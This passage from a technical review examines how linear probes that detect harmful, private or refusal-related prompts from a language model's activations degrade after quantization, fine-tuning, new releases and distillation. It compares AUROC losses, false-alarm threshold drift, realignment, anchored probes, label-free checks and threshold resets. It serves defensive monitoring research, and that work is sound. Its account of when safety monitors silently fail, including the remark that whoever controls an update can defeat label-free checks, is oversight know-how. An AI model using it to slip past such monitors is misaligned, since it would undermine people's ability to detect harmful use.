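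QLoRA looks like the most harmful update, and Duan suggests that quantization becomes riskier when a developer combines it with fine-tuning. But the only QLoRA adapter was trained on safety data, while the LoRA figures pool safety, privacy and general adapters, so the training data may explain some of the difference. When Bakker and Louizos trained both kinds of adapter on the same data, they found no consistent difference. On the 3B model, standard probes lost 0.093 and 0.098 under QLoRA, and 0.097 and 0.080 under LoRA. On the 7B model, the largest loss came from LoRA.

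The task mattered about as much as the update. Big drops occurred in 57% of privacy cells, 36% of harmfulness cells, 21% of high-stakes cells and 8% of refusal cells. These rates include quantized cells, which make up a third of all cells but had only 16 of the 768 big drops. Among fine-tuned cells alone, the rate must therefore be between 82% and 86% for privacy and at most 12% for refusal.

It is less clear why privacy probes did so badly. Duan suggests that the presence of a name or a number is a narrow feature, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than a broad one such as harmfulness. Some of the updates also retrained how the model handles personal information. But that retraining can't be the whole explanation, because privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC under each of the three updates in a later repair experiment. Their failure rate was 28%, against 4% for harmfulness probes,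 partly because they started with a lower AUROC. Before any update, the median privacy probe had an AUROC of 0.848 and needed to lose only 0.15 to fail, whereas the median harmfulness probe started at 0.946.

AUROC understates the practical damage for some tasks. The high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 of AUROC, but their detection rate at 1% false positives fell by a median of 12 percentage points. For the harmfulness probes, it fell by 10 points. These drops already account for adjusting the threshold to keep false positives at 1%, so resetting it would not recover the losses. The detection rates are noisy because each test set had about 150 benign prompts, and 1% of that is one or two prompts.

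The benchmark's focus on prompts may also make the results look better than they would for some deployed probes. In a small check of 12 cells, the mean or median drop was 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

### Moved information and erased information

A frozen probe can lose accuracy because the update destroyed the information the probe used or moved it to a different direction in activation space. Fitting a new probe on labeled activations from the updated model distinguishes the two cases. If the new probe does no better than the frozen one, no linear probe can recover the lost accuracy.

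Across 42 cells, Duan's retrained probes recovered a median of 0.981 of the lost AUROC. At the median, a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would return to about 0.948. So in most cases, the updated model still separated the two classes along some direction. The retrained probes may use different features from the old ones, though, and the median does not rule out a few cases of real erasure.

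This result suggests why quantization and fine-tuning affect probes differently. Quantization methods try to keep the model's outputs the same, and in practice they mostly preserve its activations too. Fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs, and ordinary training does nothing to preserve the activations a probe relies on. As the previous section showed, similar outputs do not guarantee similar activations, so quantization is usually safe for probes in practice but has exceptions, such as the layer in Qwen2.5-3B.

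### Forecasting which probes will degrade

Testing every probe after every update takes labelled examples and time. Duan therefore trained a predictor to estimate each cell's change in AUROC before anyone tests the updated model. Its inputs fall into four groups:

- The first group describes the cell: the model, task, update, update family and layer.
- The second measures the probe's quality on the reference checkpoint, such as its AUROC, its calibration error and its detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate.
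- The third covers likely weak points, such as how far the probe was above the minimum AUROC of 0.75, or whether the purpose of the update matches the probe's task.
- The fourth describes the geometry of the reference activations: the distance between the means of the two classes, their separation relative to their spread, the length of the probe's weight vector, and the margins by which the probe classified its training examples.

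The predictors were standard ones, either a regularised linear regression or one of three methods that combine many decision trees.

Duan compared the predictors with eight lookup tables, because a predictor can score well here merely by learning that LoRA causes larger losses than quantization. The simplest table predicts the overall mean loss for every cell. The most detailed table predicts the mean loss of training cells with the same update, layer, task and model. If the update is not in the training data, the table falls back on attributes that are, such as the layer and task.

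To simulate new situations, Duan left out all cells of one group, trained on the rest, and forecast the changes in the missing group. Duan scored the forecasts by their Spearman rank correlation with the actual changes, where 1 means the forecast ranked the cells correctly and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated. The target, set in advance, was to beat the best lookup table by 0.05 in at least two of the four schemes.

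| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One task | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One update family | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

The predictor met the target, with three schemes above the margin, but missed it on an unseen model, the case deployers would care about most. The benchmark has only two models, so the predictor had to learn from one and forecast the other, and it is hard to know whether more models would help.

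The two largest margins may overstate the predictors' advantage over the lookup tables. When Duan left out the LoRA family, the training data still included the merged LoRA cells, whose losses were almost identical to those left out. A predictor given the purpose of each update could use that match, while a lookup table keyed on the update's name could not. The same happens when a single LoRA adapter is left out. Leaving out a task or a model gives the predictor no such advantage, and the margins in those two schemes were small. The comparison also tends to favour the predictors because it sets the best of 16 combinations of predictor and inputs against the best of eight tables. For an unseen task, the best combination cleared the margin by only 0.003.

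A good ranking also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of the loss itself. With all four groups of inputs, the predictor's average error was 0.024, so if it forecasts a loss of 0.037, the true loss could easily be on either side of the 0.05 line. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide which probes to test first, but says that it must not replace the tests. When 30% of cells could be checked, choosing them with the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives did. Even this use requires knowing what the fine-tuning was for, which a deployer often won't know for a new release.

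### Realignment

If an update has changed how activations encode information without erasing it, a deployer could map the new activations back towards the old ones. To realign them, the deployer runs unlabelled prompts through both the reference checkpoint and the updated model, which gives a pair of activations, h_old and h_new, for each prompt. The deployer then fits a matrix A that makes A·h_new close to h_old, for instance by minimising the sum of ‖A·h_new − h_old‖² over the prompts. The frozen probe scores A·h_new instead of h_new. All probes on a layer can use the same matrix, whatever their task.

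The method needs no labels, but it needs the old model's activations for the same prompts. It can also overfit because an unrestricted matrix A has so many entries, about 12.8 million for Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 coordinates. Duan doesn't specify how to fit A, so the method is hard to reproduce exactly.

Duan tested realignment as the first in a series of increasingly demanding repairs. The later ones were recalibrating the scores, fitting a small new classifier on a few labels, and fully retraining the probe. In a grid of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111.

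The rule for a successful repair was lenient, since a probe only had to recover half of its lost AUROC or get back above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 counts as repaired at 0.90, though a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 is still big by the benchmark's criterion. A privacy probe that fell from 0.85 to 0.65 counts as repaired at 0.71.

The AUROCs are better evidence than the count of 111. Privacy probes recovered to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Two controls, a random rotation and a map fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts, made the probes much worse, so the gain depended on pairing the right activations.

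Realignment has worked less well in other studies. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which realigned probes sometimes performed worse than a retrained probe, or even worse than the unchanged frozen one. In Shire and Kim's own experiments, realignment preserved AUROC, but the false-positive rate usually missed its target.

### Anchored probes

Bakker and Louizos try to prevent the loss by changing the probe's input. They choose a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors, and record the model's activations for each one. They then represent every prompt by the angles between its activation u and each anchor's activation v, where each angle is arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)). The probe is an ordinary linear classifier on these angles, so with 315 anchors it has 315 inputs.

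A local anchored probe computes the angles at one layer, while a global anchored probe joins the activations of several layers into one long vector and computes the angles between those vectors. For Qwen2.5-3B, six layers of 2,048 numbers each make a vector of 12,288 numbers. The global probe doesn't rescale the layers before joining them, so layers with larger activations influence the angle more.

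Bakker and Louizos largely followed Duan's refusal task to test model updates, using XSTest prompts and the same six layers on the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. They used 315 of the 450 prompts as both training data and anchors, and the other 135 for testing. They then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Half of the examples kept their original answer, and the other half were unsafe requests paired with a short refusal. The table gives the mean drop in AUROC over nine runs for each setting, with results for the standard and local probes averaged over the six layers. Standard errors range from 0.002 to 0.017.

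| Model | Update | Examples | Standard | Global anchored | Local anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | QLoRA | 256 | 0.093 | 0.042 | 0.074 |
| 3B | QLoRA | 512 | 0.098 | 0.033 | 0.071 |
| 3B | LoRA | 256 | 0.097 | 0.033 | 0.068 |
| 3B | LoRA | 512 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| 7B | QLoRA | 256 | 0.048 | 0.001 | 0.067 |
| 7B | QLoRA | 512 | 0.058 | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| 7B | LoRA | 256 | 0.081 | 0.003 | 0.130 |
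| 7B | LoRA | 512 | 0.051 | 0.004 | 0.065 |

The losses of the standard probes are hard to reconcile with Duan's finding that refusal probes are stable. In the repair experiment, which used the same XSTest task, refusal probes had a median loss of at most 0.010 under any update, while here the mean loss on the 7B model is five to eight times that. The mean and median can differ this way if losses are large at one or two layers and small at the others, and the fine-tuning data may also differ in ways that affect the results. Until someone compares the two experiments directly, it would be unwise to assume that refusal probes remain reliable after updates.

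Global anchoring reduced the loss in every setting. Local anchoring helped on the 3B model but increased the loss in all four settings on the 7B model, by as much as 0.049. This casts doubt on whether the angles themselves protect the global probe. The global probe also reads six layers, while the standard probe reads one, so damage to any one layer may matter less. The update experiment didn't include a standard probe trained on all six layers together, so it can't separate the two explanations.

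In the table, the anchors' activations come from the original model, so the probe compares new activations with old ones. A deployer could instead run the anchor prompts through the updated model. If fine-tuning had only rotated all activations together, every angle between them would then stay the same, and the probe would perform as well as before.

Bakker and Louizos found that with new anchor activations, local probes lost less than standard probes in all eight settings, and the worst loss on the 7B model fell from 0.130 to 0.067. The local probes still lost between 0.026 and 0.076, so the updates did more than rotate the activations. Global probes gained little and sometimes did worse. On the 3B model with 512 examples, their losses rose from 0.033 and 0.036 to 0.058 and 0.065.

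The global probe's advantage is also sensitive to whether the probe uses angles or their cosines. Bakker and Louizos repeated the test with cosines, keeping the original anchors. An angle and its cosine carry the same information, but the global probe's loss roughly doubled on the 3B model, to between 0.063 and 0.077. On the 7B model it also rose, but never above 0.024.

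## A fixed alarm threshold across public model releases

Duan judged frozen probes mainly by AUROC, but an update can move benign scores past the threshold without changing the ranking, as in the shifted-scores example. Shire and Kim tested how often this happens when the developer of an open model releases a new version.

### The experiment

The probe is a logistic regression that reads a model's activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the prompt. For each older checkpoint, Shire and Kim trained five probes on 3,200 prompts each, about half of them harmful. They chose the layer and regularisation strength that gave the best AUROC on held-out prompts, and set the threshold so that at most 1% of a separate pool of benign prompts reached it. They then ran the same prompts through the newer checkpoint and applied the old probe and threshold unchanged.

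The main results cover 16 public updates. Two of them were tested on both Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, which makes 18 pairs of update and dataset, or cells. A cell counts as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls to half or less. Shire and Kim chose these cutoffs after seeing the first scores, so the counts of damaged cells describe the data and do not test a prediction.

With 1,000 benign prompts, a 1% threshold depends on about ten of them, so an unlucky split could falsely suggest damage or hide it. To reduce this risk, Shire and Kim split the benign prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it, then averaged the results. They also ran one unchanged model on two types of GPU. The activations differed slightly at 16 of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by at most 0.3% of its value, so changing hardware alone would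 not produce damage as large as they were looking for.

### Excess alarms in the first phase

The first phase had seven updates. Six turned a base model, which only continues text, into an instruct model, which answers requests. The seventh replaced a base model with its next version. The ratio in the table is the new false-positive rate divided by the old one, averaged over the 1,000 splits.

| Update | Prompts | Ratio | Detection before and after | Change in AUROC |
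|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to Instruct | Aegis | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | −0.006 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to Instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3%, 89.4% | −0.004 |
| Gemma-2-9B to instruct | Aegis | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | +0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | Aegis | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B to Instruct | Aegis | 3.1 | 38.0%, 57.0% | +0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B to Instruct | Aegis | 2.4 | 42.0%, 54.1% | +0.005 |
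| Llama-3.1-8B to Instruct | Aegis | 2.2 | 41.1%, 53.5% | +0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B to Instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 69.6%, 79.8% | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Instruct | Aegis | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | +0.004 |

Eight of the nine cells had excess alarms. In the worst one, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by 0.0058. That was the largest AUROC change in any of the 18 cells, but it is far too small to alert someone who monitors only the ranking.

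Detection rose in every cell and doubled in the worst one. The update had mainly pushed all scores up, but a reviewer with only harmful test prompts would conclude that the new model had improved the probe.

Three of the eight failures are marginal because the ratio fell below 2 on some splits. These are the three cells in which Llama-3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B became an instruct model. But the table shows only the layer each probe used. The damage was often worse at other layers, and all nine cells, including Qwen's, had a layer where the false-positive rate more than tripled.

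### Mixed results in the second phase

The second phase had nine updates, all tested on WildGuardMix. Four were new versions of instruct models, and the other five were single steps of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Update | Ratio | Detection before and after | Change in AUROC |
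|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.87 | 71.0%, 89.8% | +0.003 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 3.1 | 2.25 | 77.3%, 83.9% | −0.001 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 73.2%, 74.1% | −0.001 |
| OLMo-2-7B, DPO to final | 1.06 | 83.1%, 83.5% | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.000 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 2.5 | 1.03 | 74.3%, 69.7% | −0.004 |
| Tulu-3-8B, DPO to final | 0.91 | 82.8%, 81.4% | 0.000 |
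| Tulu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | 0.78 | 82.5%, 77.8% | −0.001 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | −0.004 |

Three of the nine cells were damaged, two by excess alarms and one, a Mistral cell, by too few. In the Mistral cell, false positives almost disappeared and detection of harmful prompts fell from 73.8% to 36.5% after the update. This is the more misleading kind of failure, as in the worked example, but it occurred in only one of the 18 cells, which is too few to estimate how often updates cause it. The release changed the model's weights, how it encodes word positions, and how much earlier text it can use, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes.

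The four post-training steps after SFT had much milder effects, with ratios between 0.78 and 1.06. Shire and Kim describe a similar pattern in an anonymous study from October 2026, which tested probes on checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B with a threshold set for 5% false positives. The rankings held while the threshold drifted, and updates to an already post-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to a base model did.

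### Why the two phases cannot be compared

The drop from eight failures in nine to three in nine may mean that turning a base model into an assistant does more damage than later updates, but the two phases also differed in how prompts were presented. In the first phase, every model got the bare prompt, even the instruct models, which expect a chat template (fixed text that marks where the user's message begins and ends). In the second phase, each instruct model got its own template, and the probe averaged only over the user's message.

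The two phases also differed in how updates were chosen. Shire and Kim picked the second-phase updates by a rule fixed before any evaluation scores existed, but no written rule survives for the first phase, which may therefore contain a disproportionate number of bad cases.

Even within the second phase, the cause of the excess alarms is unclear. The text around the prompt changed in three of the nine updates (the OLMo-2 base-to-SFT step, the Llama release and the Qwen release), and both cells with excess alarms are among those three. Of the six updates that did not change the text, only the Mistral one caused damage. A new default system message might therefore harm a probe as much as new weights do.

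The direction of failure also depends on which tokens the probe reads. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last token of the templated prompt. No cell had excess alarms. The Llama and Qwen updates produced too few alarms, with ratios of 0.50 and 0.24, and the OLMo-2 step was no longer damaged. These probes also used newly chosen layers and regularisation, so token position may not fully explain the change. A deployer cannot assume that another team's result for the same release applies to a slightly different probe.

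With a threshold set for 5% false positives, five of the 18 cells had excess alarms, one had too few, and 12 were undamaged. Damage is measured as a ratio, so the 5% target can look safer than the 1% target while adding more false alarms. In the example with normally distributed scores, an upward shift of 0.5 multiplies a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 5% rate by only 2.5, but it adds 24 false alarms per 1,000 benign prompts in the first case and 76 in the second.

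### The two-moment model

To explain the changed false-positive rates, Shire and Kim used their two-moment model. It rescales each old benign score x to x′ = μ_new + (x − μ_old) · σ_new/σ_old, then counts how many rescaled scores reach the old threshold.

Suppose the old benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.326. After an update, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.2. An old score x becomes 0.5 + 1.2x, which reaches the threshold if x was at least 1.522. If 20 of 2,000 old scores were above 2.326 and 128 were above 1.522, the modelled false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 6.4%. If only the mean had changed, the cutoff for old scores would have been 1.826, and the rate for normally distributed scores would have risen only to 3.4%. A modest increase in spread can raise the false-alarm rate as much as a shift in the mean does, because the threshold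 is far out in the tail.

Before any second-phase evaluation scores existed, Shire and Kim recorded predictions about how well the model would do on nine updates at seven layers each (63 cells). The modelled change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of the cells, compared with 73.0% for a version that allowed only a shift.

The 90.5% overstates how well the model predicts changes, because the rate barely moved in 41 of the 63 cells. Always predicting "no change" would have been within a factor of 1.5 in those 41 cells, or 65% of the total. The 22 cells where the rate did move are a better test. The two-moment model was within that factor in 17 of them, or 77%, and the shift-only version in 9. The result was stronger in the first phase, where Shire and Kim fitted the model after the fact. It was close enough in 103 of the 120 cells that moved, compared with 32 for a shift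 alone.

The two-moment model explains a change in a prompt set's false-positive rate after the update but does not forecast it, because the calculation requires the new scores for those same prompts. Anyone with those scores can count the false positives directly.

The model is still useful for diagnosis. If a shift and a stretch account for most of the degradation, the probe still orders benign prompts much as before, and a new threshold should restore the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim also trained new probes on the updated models and found a median AUROC gain of only 0.002 over the frozen probes, so the updates evidently did little to reduce the frozen probes' ability to separate the two classes.

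### Checks that need no new labels

The estimated-rate check applies the same idea to prompts that a deployer already has. The deployer keeps the benign prompts that set the threshold, scores them with the updated model, and compares two normal tails at the threshold T:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ_new)/σ_new)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ_old)/σ_old)]

If G is at least 2 or at most 0.5, the check raises an alarm. In the example above, G is about 6.4.

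Shire and Kim scored the check on benign prompts not used to calculate G. The test covered the nine first-phase cells at every second layer, for a total of 156 layer cells. On an average split, about 103 of these were damaged. For comparison, they built an AUROC rule that raises an alarm for a big drop or an operational failure by Duan's criteria.

| Check | Damaged layer cells flagged | Undamaged layer cells cleared |
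|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule flagged only two of 156 layer cells. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised too many alarms, flagging nearly half of the harmless cells, because it also responds to changes far from the threshold.

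The direct count does about as well as the estimated rate and is simpler, so a deployer with a large enough pool has little reason to prefer the normal approximation. Both methods make errors, partly because the stored prompts and the test prompts are different samples, and a true ratio near 2 can land on either side of the cutoff. Some updates also had worse results than the averages. For the Qwen2.5 update, the estimated-rate check caught only about one of the three damaged layers. For Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, it raised an alarm on two of the three undamaged layers.

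Testing on stored prompts can also miss an increase in false positives on other kinds of benign prompt. The Phi update raised the false-positive rate on WildGuardMix by only 17%, but it more than doubled the number of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts that the same probe flagged. A layer-16 probe flagged 5.3% of these XSTest prompts on the base Mistral-7B v0.1 and 48.0% on the instruct version. A company whose users often ask about killing processes or shooting photographs should keep such prompts in its pool.

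All of these checks assume an honest supplier: whoever controls an update or the stored prompts can defeat label-free checks.

### Two failures of distance as a guide

The results give little support for skipping the checks after a small update, whether its size is measured by the change in the model's activations or by the amount of training.

The update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B tripled a probe's false-positive rate, even though CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer. For the Mistral update with the seventeenfold rise, the lowest CKA was 0.918. Any CKA cutoff that a deployer would naturally choose, such as 0.95, would have missed the Llama update.

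Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B v0.1 on three datasets, stopping after 25, 100 and 400 steps. Damage was largest at 25 steps for all three datasets, although they had predicted that it would not fall as training continued. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the false-positive rate typically missed its target across layers by a factor of about 10 after 25 steps, 4.6 after 100, and between 5 and 8 after 400.

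It isn't clear why the 25-step run, which used only 400 examples, did the most harm. It also moved the activations furthest. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean benign activation had moved by 51 after 25 steps and by 25 after 400 steps, in units of each coordinate's standard deviation. This result is evidence against using training steps to measure distance. It is weaker evidence against using distances between activations, though the earlier comparison with Alpaca showed that a larger shift does not always do more damage.

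### Safety training and general training

At every number of training steps, the safety adapters moved the false-positive rate much further from its target than the general adapter, which was trained on Alpaca. Besides PKU-SafeRLHF, Shire and Kim trained safety adapters on HH-harmless, a collection of conversations for teaching models to avoid harmful answers. After 25 steps on HH-harmless, the false-positive rate typically missed its target by a factor of about 14, and at the worst layer it was 34 times the target. After 25 steps on Alpaca, no layer averaged more than 1.6 times the target.

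The HH-harmless training data overlapped with the prompts used to test the probe, so this result should be read with caution. Shire and Kim had removed conversations that opened with a test prompt but had not checked the user's later messages. Of the 6,400 conversations used in training by step 400, 810 contained a test prompt. HH-harmless was still more damaging than Alpaca after they dropped the overlapping prompts from the test. PKU-SafeRLHF had no exact overlap, so it gives the cleaner comparison, although nobody checked for paraphrases.

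Shire and Kim offer an interpretation, suggesting that safety training moves benign prompts towards the probe's "harmful" side. The mean benign activation did move slightly in that direction under both safety adapters and slightly away from it under Alpaca. A competing explanation is that the safety adapters moved the activations further in the same number of steps. Each dataset had only one training run, so the size of the gap could change with another random seed. If the pattern holds, the updates meant to make a model safer would be the ones most likely to disrupt its harm detector.

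### Setting the threshold again

The simplest repair is to run the stored benign prompts through the updated model and choose a new 1% threshold from their scores. In all nine first-phase cells, this brought the average false-positive rate on other benign prompts to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It needs no new labels and leaves the probe unchanged. The deployer must keep the prompts themselves, because their old scores can't be used to set the new threshold.

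A new threshold does not guarantee the old detection rate. In most cells, detection returned to about its earlier level or better, but Mistral-7B was an exception. On WildGuardMix, its probe caught 71.3% of harmful prompts before the update and 62.6% afterward with the new threshold. The update therefore lowered detection by nearly nine points at the same false-positive rate, while lowering AUROC by only 0.004.

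The benign prompts must also come from the right population. In the anonymous study of OLMo-3 and Apertus, as Shire and Kim describe it, a new threshold restored the false-positive rate only if the benign inputs came from the population used to validate the old one. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) shows that a mismatched population can raise the false-positive rate even without a model update. It set thresholds for several jailbreak detectors at 5% false positives on Dolly, a curated set of benign prompts, and applied them to prompts from real users. The false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, because the curated prompts tended to get lower scores. Each threshold came from only 200 prompts, but most of the excesses were too large for sampling error to explain.

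Live traffic comes from the right population but contains an unknown number of harmful prompts. Shire and Kim tried adjusting the threshold so that the same share of all traffic exceeded it before and after the update. This worked while harmful prompts remained at 1% of traffic. When harmful prompts rose to 5% after the update, the method set the threshold too high, and detection on Aegis fell to between 20% and 23%. This kind of repair would therefore fail during a surge of attacks.

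Another repair re-estimates the mean and standard deviation that the probe uses to standardise each coordinate of the activations. When the new estimates came from the probe's original training prompts, half of them harmful, the false-positive rate returned to 1.0 to 1.7 times its target. When they came from traffic that was 99% benign, the rate was 5 to 24 times the target, worse than with no repair in eight of nine cells. This is because the original statistics placed zero midway between benign and harmful prompts, while mostly benign traffic moves it to the middle of the benign prompts, which raises all the benign prompts' scores.

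Realignment, which maps the new activations back towards the old ones, also did poorly at keeping the false-positive rate near its target. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of map on stored prompts and kept the old threshold. The first, a regularised linear regression, left the false-positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases (nine from each phase and nine from the LoRA runs). The second, which can only rotate or reflect the activations and move their mean, missed by that much in 13 of the 27. AUROC stayed high with both maps, but it had not fallen far enough before realignment to need repair. Duan reported success with realignment but judged it by AUROC alone, which does not show that a realigned probe can keep its old threshold. A deployer who realigns a probe still needs to measure its false-positive rate and probably needs a new threshold.

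Berlin extends the threshold reset to a detector with several thresholds. The method converts raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. At each release, the developer refits the conversion to the new model's scores on benign inputs. A customer's rule to block at 0.5 and alert at 0.3 then keeps the same false-positive rates, even though the raw scores have changed.

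The evidence for this method is narrow. Berlin fitted the conversion for a credit-card fraud detector on about 60,000 legitimate transactions and tested it on 139,000 others. The false-positive rate was 1.02% at the 1% setting and 0.0093% at the 0.01% setting, though the second figure is based on only 13 false positives. The test did not involve a language model or a model update, so it shows only that the conversion is accurate for new items from the same population. Berlin notes that a change in legitimate users' behaviour would shift the false-positive rate at every threshold. The method also does not guarantee any level of detection, so the scale could be perfectly calibrated even if the detector had stopped catching anything.

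### The disagreement over AUROC

The AUROC losses in these experiments are much smaller than those in other studies. In the nine LoRA runs the median loss was about 0.009, and none of the 18 main cells lost more than 0.006. Duan found a median loss of 0.037 for LoRA, and Bakker and Louizos found mean losses of 0.051 to 0.097 for standard probes. Shire and Kim say the difference is unexplained, since the models, datasets, tasks and amounts of training all differed.

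More training is unlikely to explain the larger losses. Turning a base model into a public assistant normally takes far more training than the few hundred examples Bakker and Louizos used, yet the probes' losses were smaller on the public releases.

The way each team built its probes is a better candidate explanation. Shire and Kim report results for the layer with the best AUROC before the update, while Duan and Bakker and Louizos included the same six layers regardless of how well probes performed there. Shire and Kim's AUROC losses reached 0.106 at other layers, and 0.157 with weaker regularisation. The token position may matter too. Duan's probes read only the last token. When Shire and Kim did the same, AUROC fell by 0.048 in the OLMo-2 base-to-SFT update, whereas their token-averaged probe gained 0.003. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*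 averaged over the last eight tokens and also found small losses.

These comparisons change several things at once, so they don't show whether averaged probes at well-chosen layers are more durable. Testing that would require applying both kinds of probe to the same updates with the same prompts.

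## Harm probes carried from base models to distilled and post-trained successors

Some of the smallest AUROC losses for frozen probes followed one of the largest model updates. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained harm probes on base models and applied them unchanged to reasoning models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from the same bases on 800,000 examples. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by more than 30 degrees, but the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. If a rotation that large can have so little effect on a probe's ranking, the angle between two models' directions is a poor measure of how far a model has drifted for a detector's purposes.

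### Four base models and eight successors

The base models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each had two successors: a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's larger R1 model, and an instruction-tuned chat model from the base model's developer.

Each probe was a logistic regression on one layer's activations, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts contain the same alarming words as its 200 unsafe ones. The prompts fall into eight groups by type, and Tsatsos held out one group at a time, so each probe was tested on kinds of prompt it had not been trained on. All models got the prompt without a chat template, which keeps the inputs identical but is not how people use a chat model.

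Tsatsos's second test used 1,319 benign requests that sound alarming and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench, another public benchmark. The table shows how far the direction from the mean safe prompt to the mean unsafe prompt rotated, and how much the frozen probe's AUROC changed.

| Base model (AUROC on XSTest) | Successor | Rotation | Change on XSTest | Change on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 |
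| | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

The angle shows no clear relation to the change in AUROC, but the data do not rule out small losses. For the distilled models, the 95% intervals on XSTest extend to −0.045 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and −0.034 for Llama, and these intervals are too narrow because the eight test rounds share most of their training prompts. Some individual results were also worse than the averages. With one fixed layer for all rounds, the Llama probe lost 0.125 AUROC on prompts about historical events.

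These results make it less likely that the choice of layer explains the larger losses Duan found. Tsatsos also tested a simpler probe, which scores prompts along the line between the two class means, at every layer of every model. Its worst loss at any layer was 0.030, below Duan's median loss of 0.037 for LoRA.

Distillation rotated the safety direction about as much as it rotated 38 control directions, which Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". The direction for prompt length rotated further than the safety direction in all four model families.

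### From an angle to a share of the separation

To see how much a rotation ought to cost, suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, and that their means are d′σ apart. The AUROC formula for normally distributed scores then reduces to:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), and so d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Suppose the successor's activations form two clouds with spread σ in every direction and centres a distance D apart. The best probe points from one centre to the other and has a separation of D/σ. Along a probe at an angle θ to that line, the centres are D cos θ apart, but the spread is still σ. The probe therefore keeps a fraction cos θ of the best probe's separation, or 87% at 30 degrees and 82% at 35.

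Even if this formula held exactly, the AUROC would fall only slightly. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930, or a d′ of 2.09. Multiplying that d′ by cos 35.1° gives 1.71, or an AUROC of 0.886, which is 0.022 below the base model's 0.908. The frozen probe actually scored 0.897. The predicted loss is small partly because the successor's classes were easier to separate. In all eight cases, a probe trained and tested on the successor did better than one trained and tested on the base model.

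The differences look larger at a strict threshold. If the Llama scores were normally distributed and the threshold gave 1% false positives, the probe would catch about 33% of unsafe prompts on the base model and 30% on the distilled one. A new probe would catch 41%. A deployer who keeps the old probe because its AUROC barely changed may give up a useful improvement.

The frozen probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation available in the four distilled models, while the cosine formula predicted 82% to 86%. This is weak evidence that the formula underestimates how much separation the probes keep, since only the first difference is larger than its margin of error, and Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory. For the instruction-tuned models, the probes kept 88% to 99%, which was less than the formula predicted in two families and more in the other two.

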